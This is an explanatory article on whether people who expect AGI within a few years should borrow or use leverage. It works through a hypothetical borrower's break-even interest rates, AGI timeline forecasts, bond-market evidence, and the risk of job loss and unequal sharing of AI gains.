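# Borrowing and leverage as a response to short AGI timelines

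## Background: debt, leverage and the belief that AGI is near

Some people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years think they should borrow money now. They reason that by the time they have to repay it, either they will be much richer or nobody will be left to collect. In a hypothetical example with round figures, Nora is 35, earns $90,000 a year and holds $60,000 in a stock index fund. She thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. In December 2026 her bank offers to lend her $50,000 for five years at 8% interest, and she has to decide whether her views on AI are a reason to accept.

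AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some definitions are stricter than others, which matters when a financial decision depends on when AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the more exact definitions: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. "Short timelines" usually means the belief that AGI will probably arrive within about ten years. Nora's view fits this description. If she thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, her estimate comes to about 13% a year and 75% over ten years.

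### What the loan commits her to

The 8% is a nominal rate, meaning it isn't adjusted for inflation. If prices rise 3% in a year, the $108 Nora owes on each $100 buys only about 4.9% more than the $100 did when she borrowed it. That 4.9% is the real interest rate, though most people subtract 3% from 8% and call it 5%.

A loan's maturity is the date by which the borrower must have repaid everything, which for Nora is December 2031. She repays most of the money well before then, because the bank requires amortisation, meaning repayment of the sum borrowed in instalments over the life of the loan. She would pay about $1,014 a month for sixty months, or some $60,800 in all, and halfway through she would owe about $27,500. This is a drawback for someone with her beliefs, because if the risk is spread evenly over time, she should expect to make about 72% of the payments before AGI arrives. If the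 bank let her repay the whole sum at the end, she would have only a 50% chance of reaching that date without AGI. Long loans suit her better in this respect. On a $300,000 mortgage over thirty years at 6%, she would still owe about $279,000 after five years.

A mortgage is a secured loan, which means the lender may seize the house if Nora stops paying. The $50,000 offer is unsecured, so the bank has no particular asset to seize and must rely on her salary and, failing that, the courts. Lenders usually charge more for that risk, so Nora might pay 6% on a mortgage and 8% on an unsecured loan.

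Leverage means borrowing to hold more assets than one's own money could buy. Nora could borrow $60,000 against her $60,000 fund and own $120,000 of stock, which would give her 2x leverage. A 10% rise in the market would then earn her $12,000, a 20% gain on her own money before interest, and a 10% fall would cost her 20%. A 50% fall would leave her stock worth only what she owed, though her broker would probably have sold it before then.

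### Borrowing to spend and borrowing to own

The public argument over borrowing and short AGI timelines goes back at least to January 2017, when the economist Caplan (2017) announced a bet on the end of the world with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a reader asked how it differed from any other loan. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, now a professional AI forecaster, asked directly about loans in *How can I bet on short timelines*. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates were too low for markets to be expecting AGI soon. Two more bets followed, both with Greg Colbourn, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the first, made in June 2024, and *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes the second.

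In these exchanges, "borrow because AGI is near" has meant two different things. One is borrowing to spend. Nora might use up the $50,000 on, say, a year off work or a donation. Caplan has the selfish version in mind. He remarks that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that anyone who took the view seriously obviously would.

A loan appeals to someone with short AGI timelines if she believes a dollar will matter less to her later than it does today. She may expect to be so rich that she will not miss it, or she may expect to be dead. Kokotajlo's reason in 2020 was narrower. He put about 50% on a "point of no return" by 2030, after which nobody could steer the outcome, and he wanted money only for what it could do before then. When a reader asked whether he would not still want to live and spend during a slow decline, he answered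 that he would probably get by. He therefore considered a low-interest loan better than any bet. With a loan, he might receive $100 at once and repay something like $130 in 2035, while a bet would cost him far more.

Yet Kokotajlo did not recommend borrowing for himself. He had enough money for his research but was short of knowledge and help, which he doubted he could buy. Borrowing to spend makes sense only for someone who knows of a purchase or gift worth more now than the repayments will be later, and a person with very short timelines may not know of one. Commenting on Kokotajlo's follow-up, *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), one reader described betting on short timelines as a special case of wanting money sooner than other people do, and suggested borrowing against future income. Another thought taking out loans to hire people for AI safety work defied common sense.

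Nora might instead borrow to own. She puts the $50,000 into shares, perhaps in companies that make AI or its chips, and hopes that they will rise by more than the interest. Now she needs money to keep its value to her. Somebody has to honour her claim to the shares, and the proceeds must still buy things she wants. Someone replying to Kokotajlo in 2020 considered such a trade. Nvidia, the chipmaker, was then worth about $360 billion, and the commenter reckoned that even becoming the largest company in the world would mean only a sixfold gain, with no more than a 15% chance of it within the decade. Nvidia became the largest in 2024. An investor who had borrowed to buy the shares in 2020 and held on would have done very well, in a world where money still worked as it always had.

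An investor can be right about AGI and still not profit from such a trade. Chow and colleagues point out that well-behaved advanced AI could even lower share prices, because it would raise the interest rates at which investors discount future profits.

Which plan turns out better depends on what AGI does. Suppose it arrives in 2030 and kills everyone. If Nora borrowed to spend, she had her year off and never made the last payments. If she borrowed to own, she died with a larger portfolio that she never used. Suppose instead that AGI triples the stock market and takes her job, while landlords and banks carry on as before. The shares she bought with the loan are worth $150,000, which covers the debt and leaves her something to live on. If she spent the money instead, she owes the same instalments and has no salary. If shares climb for a few years before AGI arrives, borrowing to own could suit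 even a pessimist who sells early enough to enjoy the gain.

Investors can also use leverage to borrow for spending, as a reader of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* explained, and can do so cheaply. Nora, for example, could sell her $60,000 fund, give $30,000 away, and reinvest the other $30,000 at 2x leverage. She would still hold $60,000 of stock, but she would owe $30,000. Her broker would record her as a leveraged investor, though in substance she would have taken out a loan and given it away. The case for doing so rests on money mattering less to her later.

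### When forecasters expect AGI

Whether Nora should expect her instalments to fall due before or after AGI depends on whose forecast she trusts, and in late 2026 the forecasts differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are at the short end in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published on 10 November. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They were influenced most by an estimate from METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

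The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now holds a similar view. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

Two weeks later, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Both estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil is not convinced that AI systems with a fixed pool of chips and data can keep improving themselves long enough to fit ten years of progress into a few months. His median date for full automation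 is 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute polled a larger panel in April and May 2026 and got much later dates. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, said 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI is roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

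The forecasts differ sharply on whether AGI will arrive before a five-year loan matures in December 2031. If Patel is right, it will arrive before the last instalment and possibly before most of them. Erdil's median puts full automation nine years after Nora finishes repaying, and on the panel's figures she will almost certainly have repaid the loan from an ordinary salary before AGI arrives. The panel gives even a thirty-year mortgage, which would run to 2056, roughly an even chance of ending before AGI. Nora's own estimate of 50% by 2031 is more cautious than Patel's view and much bolder than the panel's.

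There are reasons to move the panel's dates earlier. Its survey closed on 11 May, before the run of results that changed Patel's mind. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. However, the panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and eighteen months of surprises are weak evidence about how long the last and hardest of these will take to automate.

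These forecasts are also hard for a borrower to use because they predict what AI can do, and Nora needs to know when money will stop mattering to her or when her bank will stop collecting. That might happen in the same month that AI reaches the forecast capabilities or many years later, and until then she would owe her $1,014 as usual.

Forecasts also change much faster than loan contracts. Kokotajlo wrote in late 2020 that a year or two earlier he would have given a median of 20 to 25 years. In August 2026 he gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 was likely. His dates have mostly moved closer, but they may not keep doing so. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies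 and governments took that advice, AGI would come later, but Nora's payments would still be due every month until December 2031.

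## Why a richer or shorter future makes borrowing look cheap

Most people prefer a steady standard of living to one that rises and falls from year to year. Economists call moving spending from rich years to poor ones consumption smoothing, and it explains why students borrow and well-paid workers in their fifties save. Someone who expects AGI to make her rich has the same reason to borrow as a student, and someone who expects it to kill her also has little reason to save.

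The case for borrowing depends on marginal utility, which is how much one more dollar is worth to a person in a given situation. Marginal utility falls as the person gets richer. An extra $1,000 would matter a great deal to Nora if she lived on $20,000 a year, but she would hardly notice it if she lived on $2 million.

### The rule for one more dollar

Suppose Nora can borrow a dollar today and must repay it, with interest, on a single later date. She gains whatever a dollar is worth to her now. She loses whatever the repayment would be worth to her later, multiplied by the chance that she will be alive to miss it. She should borrow if the gain is larger than the expected loss. Each further dollar makes her a little richer today and a little poorer on the repayment date, so the advantage shrinks as she borrows, and she should stop when it reaches zero. At that point

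1 = (1 + r) × β × s × E[u′(c₁) / u′(c₀)]

This is the Euler equation, which economists use to describe saving and borrowing. Here r is the real interest rate between the two dates, u′(c₀) is the marginal utility of a dollar at today's level of spending, and u′(c₁) is the marginal utility of a dollar at the later date's level. E is the average over all the futures in which she survives, and s is her chance of surviving. The factor β measures her impatience, and is 0.99 if she values a pleasure next year 1% less than the same pleasure now.

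Her break-even rate is the interest rate that makes the two sides equal. She should borrow if a bank will lend to her at a lower rate, and save if a bank pays a higher rate on deposits.

There is a shorter version for a person whose spending grows at a steady, known rate:

r = ρ + σg

Here g is the growth rate of spending, and σ measures how quickly marginal utility falls as spending rises. If σ is 1, doubling a person's spending halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If σ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. The remaining term, ρ, combines impatience with the yearly risk of death. Fearing extinction raises ρ and expecting riches raises g, so either one raises the break-even rate.

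Chow and colleagues' 2023 argument about interest rates uses this formula, with ρ set at 1% and σ at 1. With growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is then 3%. If AGI raised growth to 30%, a common benchmark for an AI-driven economic explosion, the rate would be 31%. These numbers depend heavily on σ. A later academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), gives a usual range equivalent to σ from 0.5 to 5. (Its σ is the reciprocal of the σ used here, so its formula divides g by σ.) Over that range, 30% growth would imply a real rate between 16% and 151%.

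The short formula also leaves out uncertainty about growth. The academic version subtracts a term that rises with the variance of growth, because futures in which a person is poor count for more than those in which she is rich. Greater uncertainty therefore lowers the break-even rate, even if average growth stays the same.

### Nora's break-even rate

Chow and colleagues illustrate the case for borrowing with a $10 loan. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise her income will be the same as it is now. If she borrows $10 at 0% interest, she expects to repay $5. She breaks even at an interest rate of 100%, where she would owe $20 if humanity survives.

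Nora has the same 50%, but spread over five years. Assume for now that repayment wouldn't matter to her if AGI arrived, because she would be either dead or too rich to care. Assume also that she isn't impatient and that her income stays the same if AGI doesn't arrive. She then breaks even if she has to repay $2 in 2031, after adjusting for inflation, for every $1 she borrows now. The fifth root of 2 is about 1.149, so her break-even real rate is 14.9% a year, compared with the 4.9% her bank is asking for.

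More generally, if p is the chance that repayment will be costless and repayment is due in T years, the break-even rate is (1 / (1 − p))^(1/T) − 1.

| Chance that repayment is costless by the due date | Due in 5 years | Due in 10 years | Due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| 75% | 32.0% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 25.9% | 8.0% |

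14.9% appears twice because both entries are based on Nora's yearly chance of about 13%. If that chance never changes, her break-even rate is the same for a loan of any length. A longer loan is still better for her because she benefits from the gap between 14.9% and 4.9% for more years. If she could repay the whole $50,000 with interest in December 2031, she would owe about $63,400 in today's money. She would have a 50% chance of having to pay it, so her expected cost would be $31,700. The bank's monthly instalments raise the expected cost to about $40,900, which reduces her expected gain from $18,300 to $9,100.

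The same calculation gives a much lower break-even rate for someone who expects AGI later. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation gives a rate of about 5%, almost exactly what Nora's bank charges. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%, which gives about 2%. Someone who agrees with them has practically no reason to borrow on account of AGI, even under the generous assumption that its arrival would make repayment costless.

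The comparison also depends on the kind of loan. The table below uses round, illustrative interest rates and 3% inflation. The last column gives the chance of AGI within five years at which Nora would break even if the yearly chance stayed the same afterwards.

| Loan | Quoted rate | Real rate | Chance of AGI within 5 years needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 6% | 2.9% | 13% |
| Car loan | 7% | 3.9% | 17% |
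| Unsecured personal loan | 8% | 4.9% | 21% |
| Credit card | 21% | 17.5% | 55% |

At these rates, Nora's belief that there is a 50% chance AGI will arrive by 2031 and make money worthless is enough to justify every loan except the credit card.

These rates apply only to the first dollar borrowed, which people who use the argument to justify very large debts tend to forget. Suppose Nora spends $70,000 a year, can repay the whole loan at the end of five years, and has a σ of 1. If she spends the whole loan this year, she should borrow only about $13,500 according to the Euler equation. She would then live on $83,500 this year and, if AGI hadn't arrived by December 2031, on $52,900 in the year she repaid. If she borrowed more, the chance of an even leaner year would outweigh the extra spending now, so even a 50% chance of never repaying doesn't justify borrowing as much as the bank will lend.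 She could justify a larger loan by spreading both the spending and the repayments over several years.

### If lenders agreed with her

Loans look cheap to Nora because the people who set interest rates don't share her beliefs. If everyone expected to be rich or dead by the 2030s, few people would save, borrowers would compete for the limited savings, and rates would rise until loans no longer looked cheap.

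Chow and colleagues estimated how far real interest rates would rise. In their model, the economy grows at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. There is then a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. If people expect no such AI, the model gives a real interest rate of 2.8%. If they expect it on the timeline forecast in 2022 by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median date was around 2040, the 30-year real rate is 5.9%.

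Shorter timelines have a much larger effect. If investors saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, and the same yearly chance after that, 30-year real rates would be 13.0 percentage points higher. With a 50% chance within ten years, they would be 6.5 points higher. These increases are close to the yearly chance of AI arriving, about 13% and 7% respectively, as one would expect if money loses nearly all its value soon after AI arrives. Lenders would then want to charge more interest every year to cover that risk.

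Nora's beliefs match the five-year case, so if everyone were like her, the real rate on a 30-year government bond would be nearly 16%. It was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates never went above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used. They have risen only a little since. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought it had probably risen because central banks were fighting inflation.

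Nora can interpret the gap between 16% and 2.75% as a sign that investors are badly wrong and her loan is a bargain, or as a warning that she is badly wrong herself. Chow and colleagues lean towards the second interpretation, because investors with billions at stake have a strong incentive to get this right. Even partial deference to the market would affect her decision. If she halved her probability to 25% over five years, her break-even rate would fall from 14.9% to 5.9%, only one point above what the bank charges.

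Yet it has become harder to tell from interest rates what investors believe about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that long-term US government bond yields fell around the 30 major model releases it studied between November 2022 and December 2025, although the theory predicts that good news about AI progress should raise them. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

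Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found much the same for the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate expected once temporary shocks have passed. Most US estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI releases, so AI news doesn't explain the rise.

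In the simplest version of the theory, these falls would mean that each impressive new model led investors to expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited wealth. That is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including two in which the gains from AI go mostly to people who are already rich. In one, those people may save much of what they gain, which pushes rates down. In the other, the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may not share in the gains. If either explanation is right, low interest rates are weaker evidence against short timelines than Chow and colleagues suggested in 2023. But Nora's case for borrowing is also weaker, because it assumes that if she lives, she will be among those who gain.

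### Why extinction and abundance look the same, and when they don't

In an appendix, Andrews and Farboodi model an unknown date after which people no longer care what assets they hold. The date might mark human extinction, or the start of an economy in which everyone can have whatever they want. Bond prices are the same in both cases. Lenders would have no use for repayment after that date, so they would want a high interest rate to lend money today. Borrowers wouldn't mind owing money then, because money would be worth nothing to them.

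Chow and colleagues got a similar result for 30-year rates. When they raised the chance that AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100%, keeping Cotra's dates, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Thirty years leaves plenty of time to get rich. If AI arrived in year five and growth then ran at 30%, people would be about 700 times richer by year thirty, and with a σ of 1 an extra dollar would be worth a seven-hundredth as much to them.

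On a short loan like Nora's, which lasts five years, the argument for borrowing is much stronger if she expects AGI to kill her than if she expects it to make her richer. Suppose she is sure that AGI will be safe and that her spending will grow by 30% a year once it arrives. If it came in mid-2029, she would be not quite twice as rich by December 2031, and a dollar would still be worth more than half as much to her as it is now. Averaged over all arrival dates, her break-even rate is a little under 6%, against 14.9% if AGI kills her. For the argument to work well for an optimist, the loan must be long or the wealth must come very suddenly. If AGI made Nora ten times richer by the due date, her break-even rate would be 12.7%, but if it only doubled her spending, the rate would be 5.9%.

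Extinction would cancel everyone's debts, but economic growth would help only the borrowers who share in it. If AGI left a borrower poorer, her repayments would be a heavier burden than they are now. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* notes that households that expect to be richer spend more and may borrow against their future income, while those worried about their jobs save more.

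Chow and colleagues considered this problem in 2023 and thought it was easy to exaggerate. Asset prices roughly reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth, so even if only a small elite expected to become very rich, they would save less and interest rates would rise. Chow and colleagues also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. They may be right about the elite's effect on interest rates, but that effect doesn't help Nora. If a few thousand people in California stop saving because they expect to be billionaires, her bank will charge her more, and she will have no better reason to borrow than before.

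The economist Caleb Maresca has since built a model in which the elite's gains lower interest rates instead of raising them. In the abstract, which Marginal Revolution posted as *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who hold safe bonds may get none of the gains and see their wages lose value. The bondholders' spending could fall even as the economy booms. A salaried worker in that position should not borrow to spend, even though interest rates would be very low.

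Nora could also become richer and still value an extra dollar as much as before. Chow and colleagues mention two ways this could happen in the academic version. She may care mainly about how her spending compares with other people's, in which case a boom that lifts everyone equally wouldn't make her value money any less. Or AI may bring new things to buy. If a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to her life goes on sale in 2031 for $60,000, she will badly want the money she owes the bank. Neither possibility affects the argument from extinction. Andrews and Farboodi cite a June 2026 version of that paper whose appendix still includes both among the cases in which faster growth need not raise interest rates.

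Wealth held before AGI might even become more valuable afterwards. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over human workers' jobs and income, and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology is invented. Real interest rates rise well before then, as Chow and colleagues would predict, but households also have a new reason to save, because every dollar they own at that point buys a claim on the future economy. If the world works like that, Nora can be right about both the date and the boom and still end up with a smaller share of that economy because she borrowed and spent $50,000.

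## Debt falls due in the futures where it hurts most

Nora's break-even rate of 14.9% assumes that if AGI hasn't arrived by December 2031, she will be living much as she does now. A borrower pays for a loan only in futures where she is alive and money still matters. If Nora is short of money in those futures, borrowing is far worse for her than the 14.9% rate suggests.

People who expect AGI soon make this point to one another. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) asked readers of the forum LessWrong in November whether shorter timelines had led them to save or work less. Neither of the two people who replied favoured doing so. One thought the prospect of a permanent underclass was a reason to keep saving. The other wrote that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which they have their whole life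 ahead of them.

That is good advice, but a future with a 20% chance gets only 20% of the weight. If σ is 1 and the survivors have to live on half of what they spend now, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them, yet the break-even rate on a two-year loan is still 58% a year. Their spending would have to fall by almost four-fifths before a loan at 4.9% became a bad deal. Nora's 50% over five years makes her much more vulnerable to a drop in spending.

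### How the break-even rate falls to zero

In this example, Nora again repays everything at once in December 2031, isn't impatient and has a σ of 1. She still expects repayment to cost her nothing if AGI arrives, but now she expects to live on $35,000 a year instead of $70,000 if it doesn't. At that income, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her as it is today. Each dollar she owes has a 50% chance of falling due, and losing it would then matter twice as much to her, so its expected cost is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as if she were certain to repay it at today's standard of living. Her break-even rate falls from 14.9% to zero.

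If σ is 2, a dollar becomes four times as valuable when her spending halves. She would then break even only if she repaid 50 cents for every dollar she borrowed, a rate of about −13% a year. At a real rate of 4.9%, the bank's offer becomes a bad one if her spending falls by 37% when σ is 1, or by 20% when σ is 2.

Nora could be poorer if AGI did not arrive, because she could still lose her job. AI could automate her profession in 2028 and still be years away from doing nearly all intellectual work. Or AI could fall short of investors' expectations, and she could lose both her job and half her fund if AI shares crashed.

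### When AGI arrives and the debt is still due

The calculation so far assumes that the debt does Nora no harm in any future with AGI. This favors borrowing, because AGI could also take her job while the gains go to people who own capital. If she thinks this has a 25% chance of happening by December 2031 and would halve her spending, her break-even rate is zero even if her life without AGI would be no worse than it is now. The bank's offer stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing her job this way passes about 14%, or 29% of the futures in which AGI arrives on time.

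Several recent models describe such an outcome. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers a sudden improvement in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from an outline. Chen assumed the 25% fall to show what such a shock would do to share prices, so it isn't evidence that AGI would have this effect. But even a fall of this size would be enough to make borrowing unattractive, although the country as a whole would be much richer. If Nora expected to consume 25% less in every future with AGI and the same as now otherwise, her break-even rate would be −3%.

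The outcome also depends on what kind of work she does. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, compares two long-run scenarios. In the bad one, AI replaces much low-skilled work, makes existing equipment obsolete and leaves workers less likely to move into skilled jobs, while few households own the gains. At roughly the level of automation firms choose in this scenario, low-skilled workers have about 80% less paid work and high-skilled workers about 19% more. Total household consumption falls. In the good scenario, AI raises productivity more and displaces fewer people, more households share ownership of the gains, and consumption rises. A rough comparison with US data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two. Bayraktar describes the bad scenario as a stress test, and chose several of its most important numbers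 without direct evidence.

Some workers should do very well. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages grow faster than the economy for people whose skills are needed to build AI and who also work alongside it. Other industries have to match what AI companies would pay them. If Nora has skills like these, AGI might raise her salary long before it makes her job unnecessary, and she would have more reason to borrow than an accountant with the same timelines.

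A long disruption could also make repayment painful, even if everyone eventually became rich. Suppose AGI takes Nora's job in June 2029 and the benefits don't reach her until 2034. She would have thirty instalments left, about $30,400, and no salary to pay them with. A very high average future income wouldn't help her much, because the payments would fall due during her worst few years. She might try to borrow more against her expected wealth, but lenders rarely accept a forecast in place of proof of current income.

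How bad those years are may depend largely on governments. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) simulates rapid AI adoption and tracks the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In the simulation, the share stays above 40% if the government responds within six months and on a large scale, but falls towards zero if there is no response. The model also accounts for the large part of a country's spending that comes from well-paid workers, whom AI may displace first. When they cut back, other people lose income too.

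### Saving because the future is uncertain

Someone who faces these risks has a reason to save even if her average prospects are good. Economists call this precautionary saving. Suppose that instead of a certain $70,000 to live on in 2031, Nora has an even chance of $40,000 or $100,000. The average is the same, but if σ is 1, an extra dollar in 2031 is worth about 22% more to her on average, because it gains more value in the poor outcome than it loses in the rich one. She should therefore move some money from today to 2031.

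Hayne Leland and Agnar Sandmo established this result in 1968 and 1970. It holds for anyone whose marginal utility is convex, meaning it falls steeply when she is poor and more gently as she gets richer. Their result concerns risk alone, but AGI could raise both Nora's average income and the risk around it. A higher average income is a reason to save less, so the two effects compete. *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders* (2019) finds that sufficiently cautious people spend less today when average income and risk rise together.

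This can happen even if Nora isn't unusually cautious. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of tripling her spending to $210,000 and a 50% chance of halving it to $35,000. On average, she expects to be 75% richer. But with a σ of 1, a future dollar is worth on average 0.5 × ⅓ + 0.5 × 2, or about 1.17 times as much to her as a dollar today, so she should turn down even an interest-free loan.

The bond market shows little sign of this kind of caution. Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model attributes almost none of the fall in bond yields around AI releases to greater uncertainty about consumption. However, the model treats the whole country as one consumer, so it cannot capture Nora's main risk, which is that she will do badly while the country does well.

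Savings can absorb an ordinary spell of unemployment. In the model of lifetime saving in *AI Financial Advice* (2026), people who lose their jobs barely reduce their spending, because they draw on money they set aside earlier. Nora's $60,000 fund would let her live on $35,000 a year for about twenty months if it kept its value and she had no other income. If she also had to pay the bank $1,014 a month, it would last about fifteen months. That may be enough time to find another job in a normal recession. If AGI has taken nearly all the jobs, she will run out of money either way, but about five months sooner with the loan.

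### The most she could ever repay

The natural borrowing limit is the most a person can owe and still repay in the worst case. It is important in Rao Aiyagari's 1994 model of households that cannot insure themselves against losing income. In models of this kind, including the one in *General equilibrium in a heterogeneous-agent incomplete-market economy with many consumption goods* (2019), the limit is a person's lowest possible income divided by the interest rate. If her income fell that low, interest on a debt of this size would take all of it every year.

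If Nora could always count on $12,000 a year, her limit at a real rate of 4.9% would be about $245,000. She shouldn't borrow that much, since she would have nothing left for food. But if AGI could permanently reduce her wages to zero, and she could count on no benefits or other income, her limit would be zero.

The limit applies to what she owes minus what she owns. If she borrowed $50,000 and spent it while keeping her $60,000 fund, she would still be $10,000 under the limit. If the event that cost her the job also halved the value of her fund, she would be $20,000 over it.

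In the standard theory, with a σ of 1 or more, nobody knowingly borrows over the limit. An extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as spending approaches zero, so even a tiny chance of having nothing outweighs any benefit from borrowing. This is too strict as practical advice, because a one-in-a-million disaster would rule out a student loan. Real people can fall back on relatives and unemployment benefits, and bankruptcy courts can cancel some of their debts. But the theory still helps show what AGI changes. Most salaried borrowers assume they could find some paid work if things went wrong, and AGI is a reason to doubt that.

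### If early wealth buys a share of the AI

In Maresca's 2025 model, households save to control a larger share of AI labour when it arrives. Maresca leaves open whether wealth would bring them that share through markets or through politics.

A number called λ sets how much a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more AI labour. If λ is 2, it gets 21% more. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same share, as if the government had given each worker an AI replacement and let them keep its wages. The shares are permanent, so if Nora had halved her capital to pay for a year off work, she would have half as much AI labour for life when λ is 1, and a quarter as much when λ is 2.

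In the model, households know that AI may arrive in any given year, and that productivity will then grow by 30% a year instead of 1.8%. If they all expected equal shares, they would behave as the case for borrowing predicts, consuming more than the economy produced for the first 5 to 12 years and running down its capital because they expected to be much richer later. With λ at 1, they instead start by saving about 80% of what the economy produces.

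Interest rates rise at the same time. Capital now gives its owner the usual return plus a claim on future AI labour, while a bond pays only interest. At ordinary interest rates, every household would want to borrow without limit to buy capital, so rates have to rise until lending is as attractive as owning capital. The table gives the model's first-year interest rates under Cotra's forecast and a Metaculus forecast that puts more weight on the next few years.

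| Forecast and length of loan | Equal shares of AI labour | Shares in proportion to wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 1 year | 3.05% | 9.85% |
| Cotra, 30 years | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus, 1 year | 3.07% | 16.34% |
| Metaculus, 30 years | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Making wealth matter even more has a smaller effect. With λ at 4, the one-year rate on the Metaculus forecast is 18.51%. The saving doesn't get any household ahead, because the households are identical and save equally. They give up years of consumption and end up with the same shares as before. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

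Maresca calls the 80% savings rate extreme, and nobody should expect it. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour. If companies could keep building more of it, as they do now with data centres, being poor on the day AGI arrived would be less of a permanent handicap. The model is useful here mainly because it shows that whether people should run down their capital or save most of their income depends on how they believe society will divide up AI labour.

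This is a reason not to borrow for spending, but it could be a reason to borrow to buy capital. If Nora believes the model and her bank doesn't, she can borrow at 4.9% to buy capital that she thinks is worth far more. Only capital counts in the formula for AI labour, so her debts wouldn't reduce her share. But a real government might divide the gains according to net worth, in which case $50,000 of shares bought with a $50,000 loan would add nothing to her share.

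Maresca's 2026 model gives nearly the opposite forecast, a safe interest rate close to zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding shares instead of safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract posted by Marginal Revolution. According to passages quoted in The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*, workers who cannot invest in risky assets save more to protect their purchasing power, which pushes the safe rate down. Maresca thinks the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities" for interest rates.

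Yet people in both models save more because they fear being left behind. Workers who can buy shares can also insure themselves with AI shares, which in Chen's model pay off when ordinary households lose income. But other investors want the same insurance, so with a 1% yearly chance of the shock, AI shares in the model already cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares.

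### Who should still borrow

None of this defeats the case for borrowing if the borrower is confident that AGI will bring either extinction or wealth for nearly everyone. Nora's bank charges 4.9%, and the table gives her break-even rate for several sets of beliefs about December 2031, assuming σ = 1 and a single repayment.

| Chance that repayment is costless | Chance that her spending is as now | Chance that her spending has halved | Break-even real rate |
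|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 14.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 7.4% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
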